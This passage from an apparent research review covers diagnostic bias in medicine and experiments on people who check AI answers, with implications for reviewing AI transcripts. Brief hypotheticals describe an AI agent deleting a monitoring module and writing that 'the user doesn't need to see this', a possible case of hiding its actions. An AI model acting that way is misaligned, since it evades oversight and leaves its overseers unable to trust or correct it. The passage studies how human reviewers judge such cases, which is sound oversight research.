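A false lead may also come from the case itself. One written case describes a 45-year-old lawyer with upper abdominal pain who had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago. He also drinks heavily, and his blood results and enlarged, irregular liver point to cirrhosis. Researchers call a feature like the old cancer a salient distracting finding, meaning one that strongly suggests a particular disease but is unrelated to the present problem.

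Moving such a detail within a case is a more specific test of anchoring than removing it. Readers who do worse when the detail is present may have treated it as evidence, which is sometimes reasonable. But under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence doesn't change the answer, so a reader who does worse when the detail comes first than when it comes last is giving weight to its position.

In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) found that a distracting detail made trainee doctors less accurate on complex cases when it came at the beginning. They gave 72 trainees in Rotterdam twelve cases, half simple and half complex, with the detail at the beginning, at the end or absent. The trainees diagnosed 43% of the complex cases correctly without the detail, 36% with it at the end and 18% with it at the beginning. The drop from 36% to 18% is due to position alone.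 A detail near the end had no clear effect on accuracy.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, used the same approach to study what readers do after they meet the detail. Readers should speed up if they then settle on one diagnosis and stop considering others, but slow down if the detail makes them weigh two diagnoses. Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates read twelve cases on a screen, first the history, then the physical examination, then the laboratory results. Two experts scored each diagnosis as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0).

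| Average | No misleading detail | Detail first | Detail last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.269 | 0.110 | 0.168 |
| Errors that matched the detail | 0.129 | 0.330 | 0.302 |
| Reading time per word | 0.490 s | 0.436 s | 0.463 s |

By these averages, accuracy fell by 59% with the detail first and by 38% with it last (61% and 36% in the article's text). Errors that matched the detail, such as "recurrent prostate cancer" for the lawyer, rose by 156% and 134% ("around 60%" in the text). So the detail led students toward the diagnosis it suggested, rather than just confusing them in general.

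The effect of the detail's position was less clear than in the Rotterdam study. The students did worst when the detail came first, but the difference in accuracy between seeing it first and seeing it last was not statistically significant. Their accuracy was low even without the detail, so it had little room to fall further.

Reading time fell by 11%, or about eight seconds in a 150-word case, when the detail came first. The 6% fall when it came last was not significant. The students sped up most when reading the physical examination, which came straight after the history, and this fits the idea that they had already made up their minds. Al Essa and colleagues describe the result as the first direct measurement of premature closure, though they concede that confirmation bias could also produce it. A student reading on only to check a favoured diagnosis may also read quickly.

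The researchers asked the students to imagine a crowded emergency room and work as fast as they could, and told them that "the first impression is often correct". This comes close to asking for premature closure, and the researchers accept that it may have enlarged the effect. They also report only averages for each version of the cases, and don't show that a student who read a particular case faster was more likely to get it wrong. In Mamede's later experiment, the one Dhaliwal cites, the 68 trainee doctors took longer over cases with misleading details. Misleading details evidently make some readers hurry and others slow down, so nobody could tell from reading speed alone whether a reviewer had closed a case too soon.

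### Changing one's mind halfway

These experiments mainly tested false leads, but in practice a first impression is often right, and dropping it is then a mistake. In *Swapping Horses Midstream*, Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) studied this by showing 256 practising physicians a video of a patient with possible coronary heart disease. The physicians gave their first impression halfway through and a final diagnosis at the end. The patient also mentioned stomach trouble and stress, which could also explain the symptoms.

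ALiEM's *Article Review*, a summary on a site for emergency doctors, reports that 66% of the more experienced physicians and 55% of the less experienced ones had chosen heart disease, the correct answer, at the halfway point. Less experienced physicians who had it right were more likely than their seniors to abandon it by the end, but those who had started with something else were only about as likely as their seniors to switch to heart disease.

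The physicians formed their own first impressions, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a label. It shows why how often people change their minds is a poor measure of how well they reason. A manager who praised reviewers of AI outputs for revising their verdicts could end up rewarding some for abandoning correct ones.

First diagnoses are also less fixed than the word "anchoring" may suggest. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* reports that physicians working through cases of chest pain and breathlessness changed their initial diagnosis 48% of the time. They changed it less often when they had been more certain at the start, which could reflect either anchoring or sound reasoning from well-founded certainty.

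### Looking for less, or seeing something else

*The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis* reports evidence that doctors can keep a wrong diagnosis because they interpret new information in its favour, rather than because they stop gathering information. Physicians questioned a patient whose problem could be serious or non-serious, and rated the information as they received it. Those who began with a non-serious diagnosis had much higher odds of ending with one (odds ratio 4.78), and their distorted reading of later information statistically accounted for all of this association. Physicians who ended with a non-serious diagnosis had asked for just as much information as the others. Of those who settled on a non-serious diagnosis, 70% did not refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who settled on a serious one. The physicians chose their own initial diagnoses,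 so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

Radiologists have shown the same tendency in a controlled experiment. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology* (1992), Norman, Brooks and colleagues paired hard-to-read chest films with invented patient histories. Some histories suggested bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways, and others suggested a healthy patient. The histories changed the diagnoses of both experts and novices, which is unsurprising because a history is evidence about the disease. But they also changed which features the radiologists reported on the films. A radiologist who sees more signs of disease because of the history, and then cites the signs and the history as separate evidence for the diagnosis, has counted the history twice.

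This seems to me the clinical result that should worry reviewers of AI transcripts most.

A line in an AI's output such as "the user doesn't need to see this" can be read in more than one way, like a faint shadow on an X-ray. A reviewer who has already read the label "possible sabotage" may record the line as concealment, and the next person to open the file will see "concealment" listed as a finding.

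Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that most experiments with written cases cannot separate anchoring from confirmation bias, because a suggested diagnosis gives the doctor both a starting point and a hypothesis to confirm. They propose comparing it with a cue that has no medical meaning, such as telling the doctor that this is the 47th patient of the day, and varying whether doctors form their own hypothesis before or after the cue. They also suggest checking which tests doctors order, since they take a preference for tests that could support the suggested diagnosis as a sign of confirmation bias.

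By that standard, the misled participants in Basel and the veterans' doctors both look biased towards confirmation, because both ordered more of the tests that matched the label. But doctors may order these tests to check the label, since a normal D-dimer is a strong reason to doubt a clot and a low result on the heart failure test is a reason to doubt heart failure. The neglected tests are better evidence of bias, because troponin in Basel and the clot tests in the veterans' hospitals could have revealed the alternative diagnosis.

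### Finding bias once the outcome is known

Much of the belief that premature closure is common comes from a different method, in which experts review cases that went wrong and name the reasoning errors. Eva and colleagues start from the claim that premature closure is the most common cause of diagnostic error. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, cite a study that identified cognitive factors in 96% of closed malpractice claims over missed or late emergency diagnoses. Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, looked for biases in 30 emergency cases they had selected because the diagnosis had failed. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes a study of patients who went to an ordinary ward and then needed intensive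 care within 48 hours. In that study, anchoring was the most prominent bias where the diagnoses disagreed.

The reviewers in such studies generally know that something went wrong, and this affects what they find. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues measured this effect in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), which Dhaliwal cites. Each physician read eight cases, half with an outcome that implied the working diagnosis was correct and half with one that implied it was wrong. They reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They reported each bias between 73% and 125% more often when the outcome implied an error.

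Some increase is defensible, because a wrong diagnosis is itself a modest sign of poor reasoning. But if the physicians were detecting real biases, they should have agreed on which ones were present. Their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lack of interest can hardly explain this, since Zwaan and colleagues recruited the physicians from a society for improving diagnosis.

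This undermines chart reviews that count premature closure. If the experiment's result applies to them, reviewers would have found about half as many biases in the same kind of case if it had ended well, so the rest of the count depends at least partly on their knowing the outcome. Low agreement between reviewers also means that another panel might have divided the same errors quite differently between anchoring, premature closure and confirmation bias, so the ranking of causes is even less reliable than the total.

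Premature closure is especially easy to find in hindsight. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis cannot have verified it properly, so almost any diagnostic error can be counted as premature closure. Studies of errors also leave out doctors who stopped at the same point and were right. To show that stopping early leads to errors, researchers would need to know how often it happens in cases that end well. The rates can be very different when researchers set the cases themselves. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which medical students misdiagnosed 43% of written cases. It attributed this mainly to weak skills and knowledge, and noted premature closure in only 10%.

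The reviewer who wrote "performance clean-up" and closed the case of the deleted module could be judged the same way. The entry will look like a textbook example of premature closure if the agent turns out to have been hiding its actions, but nobody will reopen the case if it turns out to have been tidying up.

One way to reduce the problem is to have software apply fixed definitions to a record of each step. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* describes a program that tracked pathologists as they examined slides on a screen. It detected at least one of the patterns it was looking for in 51.2% of the cases they got wrong and 21.0% of those they got right. Anchoring appeared in 10.7% of the wrong cases, and availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, appeared in 32.7%. These rates depend on the program's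 definitions and the order of the slides, but they cover correct diagnoses too, which chart reviews leave out. The article still names the patterns by outcome, calling them "biases" when the diagnosis was wrong and "heuristics" when it was right.

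## Trials of checklists, timeouts and other remedies in medicine

Researchers test a remedy by giving it to some doctors or students and not to others, then counting the correct diagnoses in each group, so they don't have to identify the bias behind each mistake. They have tested prepared lists of causes, general checklists, pauses for reflection, training in recognising bias, and teaching about diseases that look alike. Almost all of these trials used written or simulated cases, and most participants were students or trainees. Some studies measured only whether participants liked the remedy or could recognise biases afterwards, which is weak evidence that they would diagnose patients more accurately.

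### A list of causes for one symptom

A differential diagnosis checklist lists possible causes of one presenting problem, such as shortness of breath. It can remind a doctor of a disease they would not otherwise have considered. But no list can include every disease, and a doctor who uses one may give less thought to diseases it omits.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, looked for both effects in 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six patients on a computer, all short of breath and all played by the same actor. Each case opened with a 30-second video. The student then chose from 30 tests, including a chest X-ray and a recording of the heart sounds, interpreted the results, and gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating.

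The researchers divided the students at random. A control group of 30 gave only a final diagnosis. The researchers asked another 31 to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered before choosing one. The remaining 29 got the same instructions and an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses. Each of the list's two versions included the right diagnosis for only three of the six cases, and the researchers warned this group that the right diagnosis might be missing.

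| Average | Control | Prompt only | List without the answer | List with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Right diagnosis among those written down | – | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Tests ordered, out of 30 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| Time per case (min:s) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |
| Confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 72.8 |

Kämmer and colleagues estimate that a list containing the answer raised accuracy by 23 percentage points over the control group, after adjusting for the difficulty of the cases (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). Neither the prompt alone nor the list without the answer made a clear difference. The estimate for the list without the answer was a loss of 3 points, with an interval from a 15-point loss to a 9-point gain. The researchers had planned the trial to detect large effects, so it could easily have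 missed a moderate harm.

The prompt may have failed because it didn't lead students to consider more diagnoses. Students who received it wrote down about four per case, roughly as many as participants in earlier studies had considered without a prompt. Students whose list lacked the answer still wrote down the right diagnosis almost as often as those given only the prompt. But when they had written it down, they chose it about 65% of the time, compared with 77% for the prompt-only group. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, the list misled students when they chose among the diagnoses they had written down.

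The list raised students' accuracy by 26 points when it contained the answer and lowered it by 6 when it didn't, so it would raise accuracy on average if it contained the answer in at least roughly a fifth of cases. Even if the true loss were 15 points and the gain 23, two cases in five would be enough. A list for a common symptom should contain the answer that often, but a list for anomalous AI outputs might not. Even if average accuracy rises, the benefit goes to patients with a listed disease, and any harm falls on those with an unusual one.

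Confidence rose by about ten points with either version of the list, even though the list without the answer did not make students more accurate. Writing down alternatives may account for part of this rise, since confidence was also about six points higher with the prompt alone, although that difference was not statistically significant. Higher confidence would do less harm if it were confined to correct answers, so the researchers compared each student's confidence in right and wrong answers. They found no significant differences between the groups, but six cases per student are too few for a precise measure.

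Students in every group ordered about the same number of tests, and the tests were about equally relevant. The useful list evidently helped them draw better conclusions from the evidence rather than gather more of it. The design may explain why testing didn't change, because ordering a test took only a click and the control group already ordered 24 of the 30. Students spent 53 seconds longer on a case than the control group when the list contained the answer, and 81 seconds longer when it didn't.

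Other trials of checklists for particular tasks have had mixed results. *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of studies from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), includes one in which cardiology fellows reading electrocardiograms made an average of 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without. In another study, a checklist for examining the heart raised trainees' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but it helped only if they could gather more information while using it. A trial of a differential diagnosis checklist among primary care physicians in clinical practice found no significant difference.

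Surgical trainees did not clearly benefit either. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gave ten written cases to 36 fourth-year trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery in Peshawar. Half also received a list of possible diagnoses for each case and made slightly fewer errors than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). With 18 people in each group, the trial could have missed a useful effect. The article also doesn't report whether each list contained the right diagnosis, which determined whether the lists helped in Berlin.

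A checklist may also be of little help to someone who cannot interpret the items on it. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (2026), primary care paediatricians checked children's ECGs for signs of a higher risk of sudden cardiac death. A short checklist did not significantly improve their detection of abnormalities or their referrals to specialists. The researchers suggest that the main problem was the paediatricians' lack of expertise in reading ECGs. They also warn that a checklist can lead readers to focus on the listed items and miss others.

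### Questions that fit any case

A general checklist uses the same questions whatever the symptom. TWED, for example, is a mnemonic for four questions. The doctor asks whether there is a threat to life or limb, what else could explain the symptoms if the first idea is wrong, and whether there is enough evidence for and against the diagnosis. The fourth question, for the "D", is whether dispositional factors such as fatigue or a crowded ward may be influencing the decision.

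In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017) taught the TWED checklist to 48 final-year medical students in Malaysia in a two-hour tutorial. Two weeks later they gave these students and 40 others a ten-case test. For each question, students read about an action they might be considering, such as ordering an ECG after a blow to the chest, and then a new finding. They rated how useful the action would now be. An answer earned marks according to how many of ten emergency physicians had chosen it, so the test measured agreement with experts rather than diagnostic accuracy.

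The median score was 18.65 out of 30 with TWED and 18.15 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.159). When the researchers then compared the two halves of the test, they found that the TWED group did better in the first half (9.15 against 8.18 out of 15, p = 0.008) but not in the second (9.58 against 9.81). Chew and colleagues think the students used the checklist carefully at first, ran short of time and stopped using it. Some students said they had spent too long on the early cases and had to rush the rest.

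That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Splitting up a null result gives researchers more chances to find a difference by luck, and the two halves contained different cases. The researchers also assigned students to the tutorial by existing clinical group (two of four) rather than individually, so the groups may have differed from the start. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026), a review of diagnostic error, offers TWED as an example of how checklists can prevent premature closure, which is a stronger claim than this trial supports.

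O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested SLOW, a similar mnemonic that prompts doctors to ask whether they are sure, look for what is lacking, consider the opposite and imagine the worst case. Doctors and students solved ten online cases, most of them designed to trigger a particular bias. Those who answered the SLOW questions after each case got an average of 2.8 right, compared with 3.1 in the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.94 to 0.45). About three-quarters of the 300 people who began the trial gave too few usable answers. That left 76, fewer than half the planned number, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit.

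O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 doctors and students to think aloud while working through the cases, and gave most of them the tool. These users liked it and felt it made them more accurate and thoughtful. In the trial, however, the tool did not improve accuracy or even slow people down significantly. The researchers acknowledge that confirmation bias could tempt them to explain away their negative result.

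Doctors and students have liked TWED just as much in real clinics. In *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2019), 11 doctors and 15 medical students discussed the checklist after having it on their phones for three months. One student described a patient whom a visiting neurologist had diagnosed with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that usually weakens the reflexes. Every other clinician had accepted the diagnosis. The student found brisk reflexes, asked "what else could it be?", and looked for more evidence. The patient turned out to have a different nerve disease.

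The story shows how a checklist can interrupt diagnostic momentum, but not how often that happens or how often the same question leads someone away from a correct diagnosis. The study had no comparison group and did not measure accuracy.

Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) directly compared a general checklist with a specific one in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*. The general checklist addressed cognitive biases, and the specific one helped readers recall what they knew about ECGs. The participants were 40 first-year trainees in emergency and internal medicine and 21 more experienced cardiology fellows. Neither checklist reduced errors overall, though checklists may have helped the novices. The bias checklist did not help even on cases where the researchers had deliberately introduced a bias.

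### Pausing to reconsider

A diagnostic timeout is a planned pause in which a doctor questions the working diagnosis before acting on it. *Diagnostic Reboot*, a proposal for such reconsideration in hospitals, acknowledges a lack of real-world data, especially from inpatient wards. The relevant trials tested extra time or structured reflection, either of which a doctor might use during a timeout.

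More time alone does not seem to help. Hartigan and colleagues describe an experiment in which trainees told to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. In another, emergency physicians and trainees did no better with more time and no interruptions. The Peshawar researchers gave some trainees 15 minutes for ten cases and others 30, and found no difference in errors. This barely tested time pressure, because the two groups averaged 52 and 68 seconds per case, or about nine and eleven minutes in all.

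Deliberate reflection is a structured pause in which doctors write down their first diagnosis, reread the case, and list the findings for and against it. They then name alternatives, do the same for each, rank all the diagnoses and choose a final one. Early results were promising. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, note that the method had improved accuracy in internal medicine and general practice. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016) reviewed the evidence in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* and found that the strategies that helped most consistently were guided reflection and cognitive forcing, in which doctors make themselves reconsider at set points.

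Two of the same reviewers then tested reflection themselves. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave four written cases to 186 students in Ireland. A control group wrote down first impressions. The others used a short version of the reflection procedure, which asked for two alternative diagnoses, or a long one, which asked for six. Final accuracy was 42% with the short version and 41% with the long one, against 47% for first impressions. None of these differences was statistically significant.

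The students listed the correct diagnosis among their ideas in 70% of cases with the short version of the procedure and 72% with the long one. Some increase over the control group was inevitable, because they had several guesses and it had only one. But reflection didn't help them choose the correct diagnosis. They changed a wrong diagnosis to the correct one in 30 cases and a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 40. Asking for more alternatives had little effect, since the students who had to name six named only about three on average.

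Students in both Dublin and Berlin often wrote down the right diagnosis and then rejected it. A timeout in which students only ask "what else could it be?" doesn't solve this problem. They also needed to know which findings would distinguish between the possible diagnoses.

Reflection may work better for people who already have adequate background knowledge. Hartigan and colleagues report an experiment in which conscious deliberation made trainee doctors more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. In another experiment, reflection counteracted trainees' availability bias. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may require adequate background knowledge to succeed, but add that the trainees may simply have benefited from the extra time.

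Teaching doctors to reflect on their diagnoses doesn't necessarily make them do it later. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice trainees studied worked examples of the procedure and explained it on video. One to three weeks later, they diagnosed new cases without a reminder to reflect. They mentioned no more contradictory evidence, took no longer and were no more accurate than trainees who had only practised diagnosing cases. One possible reason is that all of the trainees already reflected on difficult cases. If they didn't, the result suggests that the procedure needs to be built into the task rather than left to memory.

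Pooling many small experiments gives a more favourable result than most of these trials do individually. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis, combined 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 participants, on tools for use during diagnosis. Excluding three experiments that included training with the tool, the average gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one.

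That gain is small, but a hospital might still want it if the tool is cheap. The meta-analysis found no significant differences between subgroups, so it doesn't establish that some users benefit more than others or that one design works better than another. The strong result in Berlin is therefore a reason to prefer specific lists with good coverage, but it doesn't prove that they are generally better.

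### Training doctors to notice bias

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician who has written widely on diagnostic error, is a leading advocate of "debiasing". On this approach, as Hartigan and colleagues explain it, a doctor must know the common biases, notice when one is at work, decide to intervene, and then apply a suitable strategy. One such strategy is a standing rule, such as always looking for a second fracture after finding the first. Studies of training have measured different steps in this sequence, and Hartigan and colleagues' review includes these examples:

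| Training and participants | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long course on error and bias, internal medicine trainees | Knowledge and recognition of biases | Improved |
| Workshop, emergency department faculty | Their own rating of their ability to spot and counter biases | Improved |
| Simulated errors followed by teaching, emergency medicine trainees | Their own account of what they had learned | Improved |
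| Workshop with practice in clinics, family medicine trainees | Recognising their own risk of bias with patients | No improvement |
| Cognitive forcing strategies, medical students | Errors in computer-based cases | No reduction |
| Cognitive errors and debiasing, mental health professionals | Accuracy in written cases of possible childhood bipolar disorder | Improved |

All three studies that measured knowledge or self-assessment had positive results, which is unsurprising because people who have just attended a workshop on biases can usually say more about them. The family medicine study is more informative because its trainees had to recognise the danger while seeing patients, and the workshop did not make them better at it. Biases operate largely outside awareness, so a doctor can define anchoring and still not notice it in their own reasoning.

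The two studies that measured diagnostic accuracy had conflicting results. The successful one covered a single difficult diagnosis, and its written cases tested for specific errors, so it was closer to teaching people about one disease and the mistakes they make in diagnosing it than to a general course on bias. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, sees little evidence overall that teaching people to recognise particular biases reduces diagnostic errors.

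### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Researchers who disagree about these remedies often also disagree about why doctors err. Croskerry and others mostly blame faulty reasoning, so they want doctors to learn to recognise risky situations and override their first impressions. Geoff Norman, Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt put more of the blame on missing knowledge, especially of how to tell similar diseases apart. They would rather teach doctors how coeliac disease differs from inflammatory bowel disease than explain what availability bias is.

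Reviews of real errors seem to support Croskerry's side. One investigation of 100 diagnostic errors attributed only about 3% to inadequate knowledge and the great majority to flawed reasoning. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) question what that classification means in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. In one of the cases, doctors wrongly diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, in a patient whose white cell count was high because of a bone marrow disease. The investigators recorded this as giving too much weight to a finding. But a doctor who knew about the marrow disease and didn't know it could raise the count would have made the same mistake. It is easier to see from a chart that a doctor misread a finding than to see what the doctor didn't know.

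Researchers have also tested remedies based on knowledge. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, recruited 91 second-year trainees in internal medicine from eight Brazilian hospitals. Each trainee spent up to two hours on either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. For every case, the trainees listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis and any expected findings that were absent. They circled the findings that pointed to only one disease, then compared their answers with a table that four experts had completed.

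A week later, in what looked like an unrelated study, the trainees read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled the bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six were something else. Each trainee had therefore trained on the diseases in half of the test and had just seen a misleading look-alike for half of it. For some trainees these were the same half, and for others they were not. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

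| | After a misleading look-alike | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

When trainees had just seen a look-alike, those with the relevant training scored 0.16 higher (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27) and gave the look-alike as their diagnosis half as often. Mamede and colleagues conclude that the training protected them against bias. They stress that it worked a week later without any reminder, which earlier training in reasoning had not done.

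The experiment gives good evidence that the training helps, but weaker evidence that it acts specifically against bias. Training raised scores by 0.16 where there was a look-alike and by 0.05 where there was none, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. To show that training protects specifically against bias, the difference between the two gains would have to be larger than chance would explain. In an equivalent comparison in the article, trainees whose training matched their look-alike averaged 0.38 over all six cases and the others averaged 0.33, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.17). The trainees may simply have done better on diseases they had studied. Even with training they got most of the difficult cases wrong, and nobody knows whether the benefit would last beyond a week.

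The other 2020 experiment, at a Dutch hospital, tested trainees' existing knowledge instead of teaching them. The researchers first exposed 62 trainees to look-alike diseases and asked them to diagnose eight new cases. They then gave each trainee two seconds at a time to recognise findings that distinguish one disease from another. In the four cases that followed a look-alike, trainees with less of this knowledge mistook the case for the look-alike an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 for those with more. Both groups spent about the same time on these cases, so slower thinking doesn't explain the difference.

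This result fits the knowledge account, as does the experiment on 68 trainees that Dhaliwal cites. But the researchers did not assign the knowledge at random, and trainees who knew more may also have differed in other ways. Seeing a look-alike did not clearly increase the trainees' errors overall (0.66 against 0.56 per trainee), so they had little bias to resist. Researchers also cannot always reproduce the effect. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes an attempt to induce availability bias in trainees that produced few biased answers.

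Mamede and Schmidt also worked with Al Essa and colleagues on the experiment that measured reading times in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers argue that premature closure results from a doctor's confidence in an early, mistaken diagnosis and is not itself a bias: "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure." If so, telling people not to close a case too soon doesn't address the cause of the error. It would be better to give them the knowledge to see that the misleading detail doesn't fit.

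Norman goes further in a commentary on the same experiment, arguing that the misleading detail is simply more clinical information to a student reading the case, and that a program applying Bayes' rule would also shift towards the diagnosis the detail suggests. To support this, Norman had an AI model work through one of the cases as a Bayesian would. Norman accepts that the argument can't explain an effect of the detail's position. That effect was small in this experiment but large in the earlier one in Rotterdam.

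Researchers who attribute diagnostic errors to faulty reasoning offer several counterarguments. O'Sullivan and Schofield say that experienced clinicians made the same errors as students on cases that required no advanced knowledge. Hartigan and colleagues accept that expertise reduces error, but note that errors persist despite years of training. They add that experienced doctors tend to commit to a diagnosis earlier, which can leave them too confident when it is wrong. Croskerry's account also gives knowledge a role, since doctors can't override a first impression unless they know what to replace it with.

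The experiment in Basel, where a simulated patient passed on a family doctor's diagnosis, is better evidence for this side than any of the chart reviews. Almost every physician who heard no diagnosis recognised the heart attack, but only about two-thirds of those who heard the wrong diagnosis did. A lack of knowledge about heart attacks can hardly explain the difference. But the physicians may have known less about the signs that separate a heart attack from a clot in the lungs, which Mamede's training teaches. A trial could settle this by teaching those signs to half of the physicians before giving all of them the wrong diagnosis.

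## Experiments on people who check AI systems

People who check an AI system often see its answer before any evidence, much as the doctors in Basel heard a family doctor's diagnosis before they questioned the patient. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online to verify it and became more confident in it, even when it was wrong.

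### Research that strengthened wrong answers

The experiment is part of research on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language.

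For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each possible answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and revised their estimates. They knew only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions. Finally, they researched the question without help from AI and gave a last estimate. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that answer.

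Participants with the research questions got 73% right and those without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have done at least as well and saved about 16 hours of research.

On the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants' average confidence in its answer rose when they read it and again after the research. It rose less than on the questions GPT-4 got right, so participants could somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

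Finding no evidence against an answer can be a good reason to trust it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should become about 83% confident, and someone who finds one should drop to about 27%. Average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 60%. The size of the fall depends on the numbers, but people who weigh evidence correctly should not, on average, grow more confident in wrong answers by researching them. Recchia's participants did grow more confident in wrong answers after researching them. They may have read supporting material too generously, or given too much weight to a search that was unlikely to expose a mistake.

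The average covers only twelve wrong answers, though, and the web may have been misleading about some of them. The experiment also had no group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. A layperson with a search engine might have made some of GPT-4's mistakes even without seeing its answer first.

When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of its six research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the questions did significantly worse than those without, while the second wave of 39 showed no difference. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some participants worked through the questions mechanically instead of assessing the answer.

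Showing people arguments for both sides looked more promising. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with a language model, and half of them first read arguments that a model had written for each of the two answers. Those who only chatted got 69% right, significantly worse than the model's 75%. Those who also read the arguments got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Reading the case for a second explanation might also help someone reviewing an anomalous output when the first explanation is wrong, but it might make them less accurate when the first is right.

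Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped, but the saved conversations give little support to this. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. They may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. The figures don't show that cross-examination does harm, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. But a person who defers whenever they are unsure provides no real check on a model that knows more than they do.

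The researchers stress that their null results have a narrow scope. They tested two simple aids with lay participants answering two-option questions, and the main experiment was large enough to detect a gain of about four questions in 48. They did not test stronger methods, such as a multi-turn debate between two AI systems with a person as judge. They think experts, or people answering easier questions, might show less confirmation bias.

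### Whether early mistakes colour later judgements

A reviewer may also have a first impression of the system as a whole. An engineer who has watched an agent make careless mistakes all week may assume that deleting the monitoring module was another careless mistake.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues studied first impressions of an AI search tool in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021). They had 110 students use the tool to decide whether the cooks in 30 videos had followed kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Everyone worked through the same rules, but some started with those the tool handled well and others with those it handled badly. About half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's results, including the video segments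 it had relied on.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors, although the order accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Explanations did not reduce errors. They made students more confident when predicting what the tool would find, but with or without them students were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

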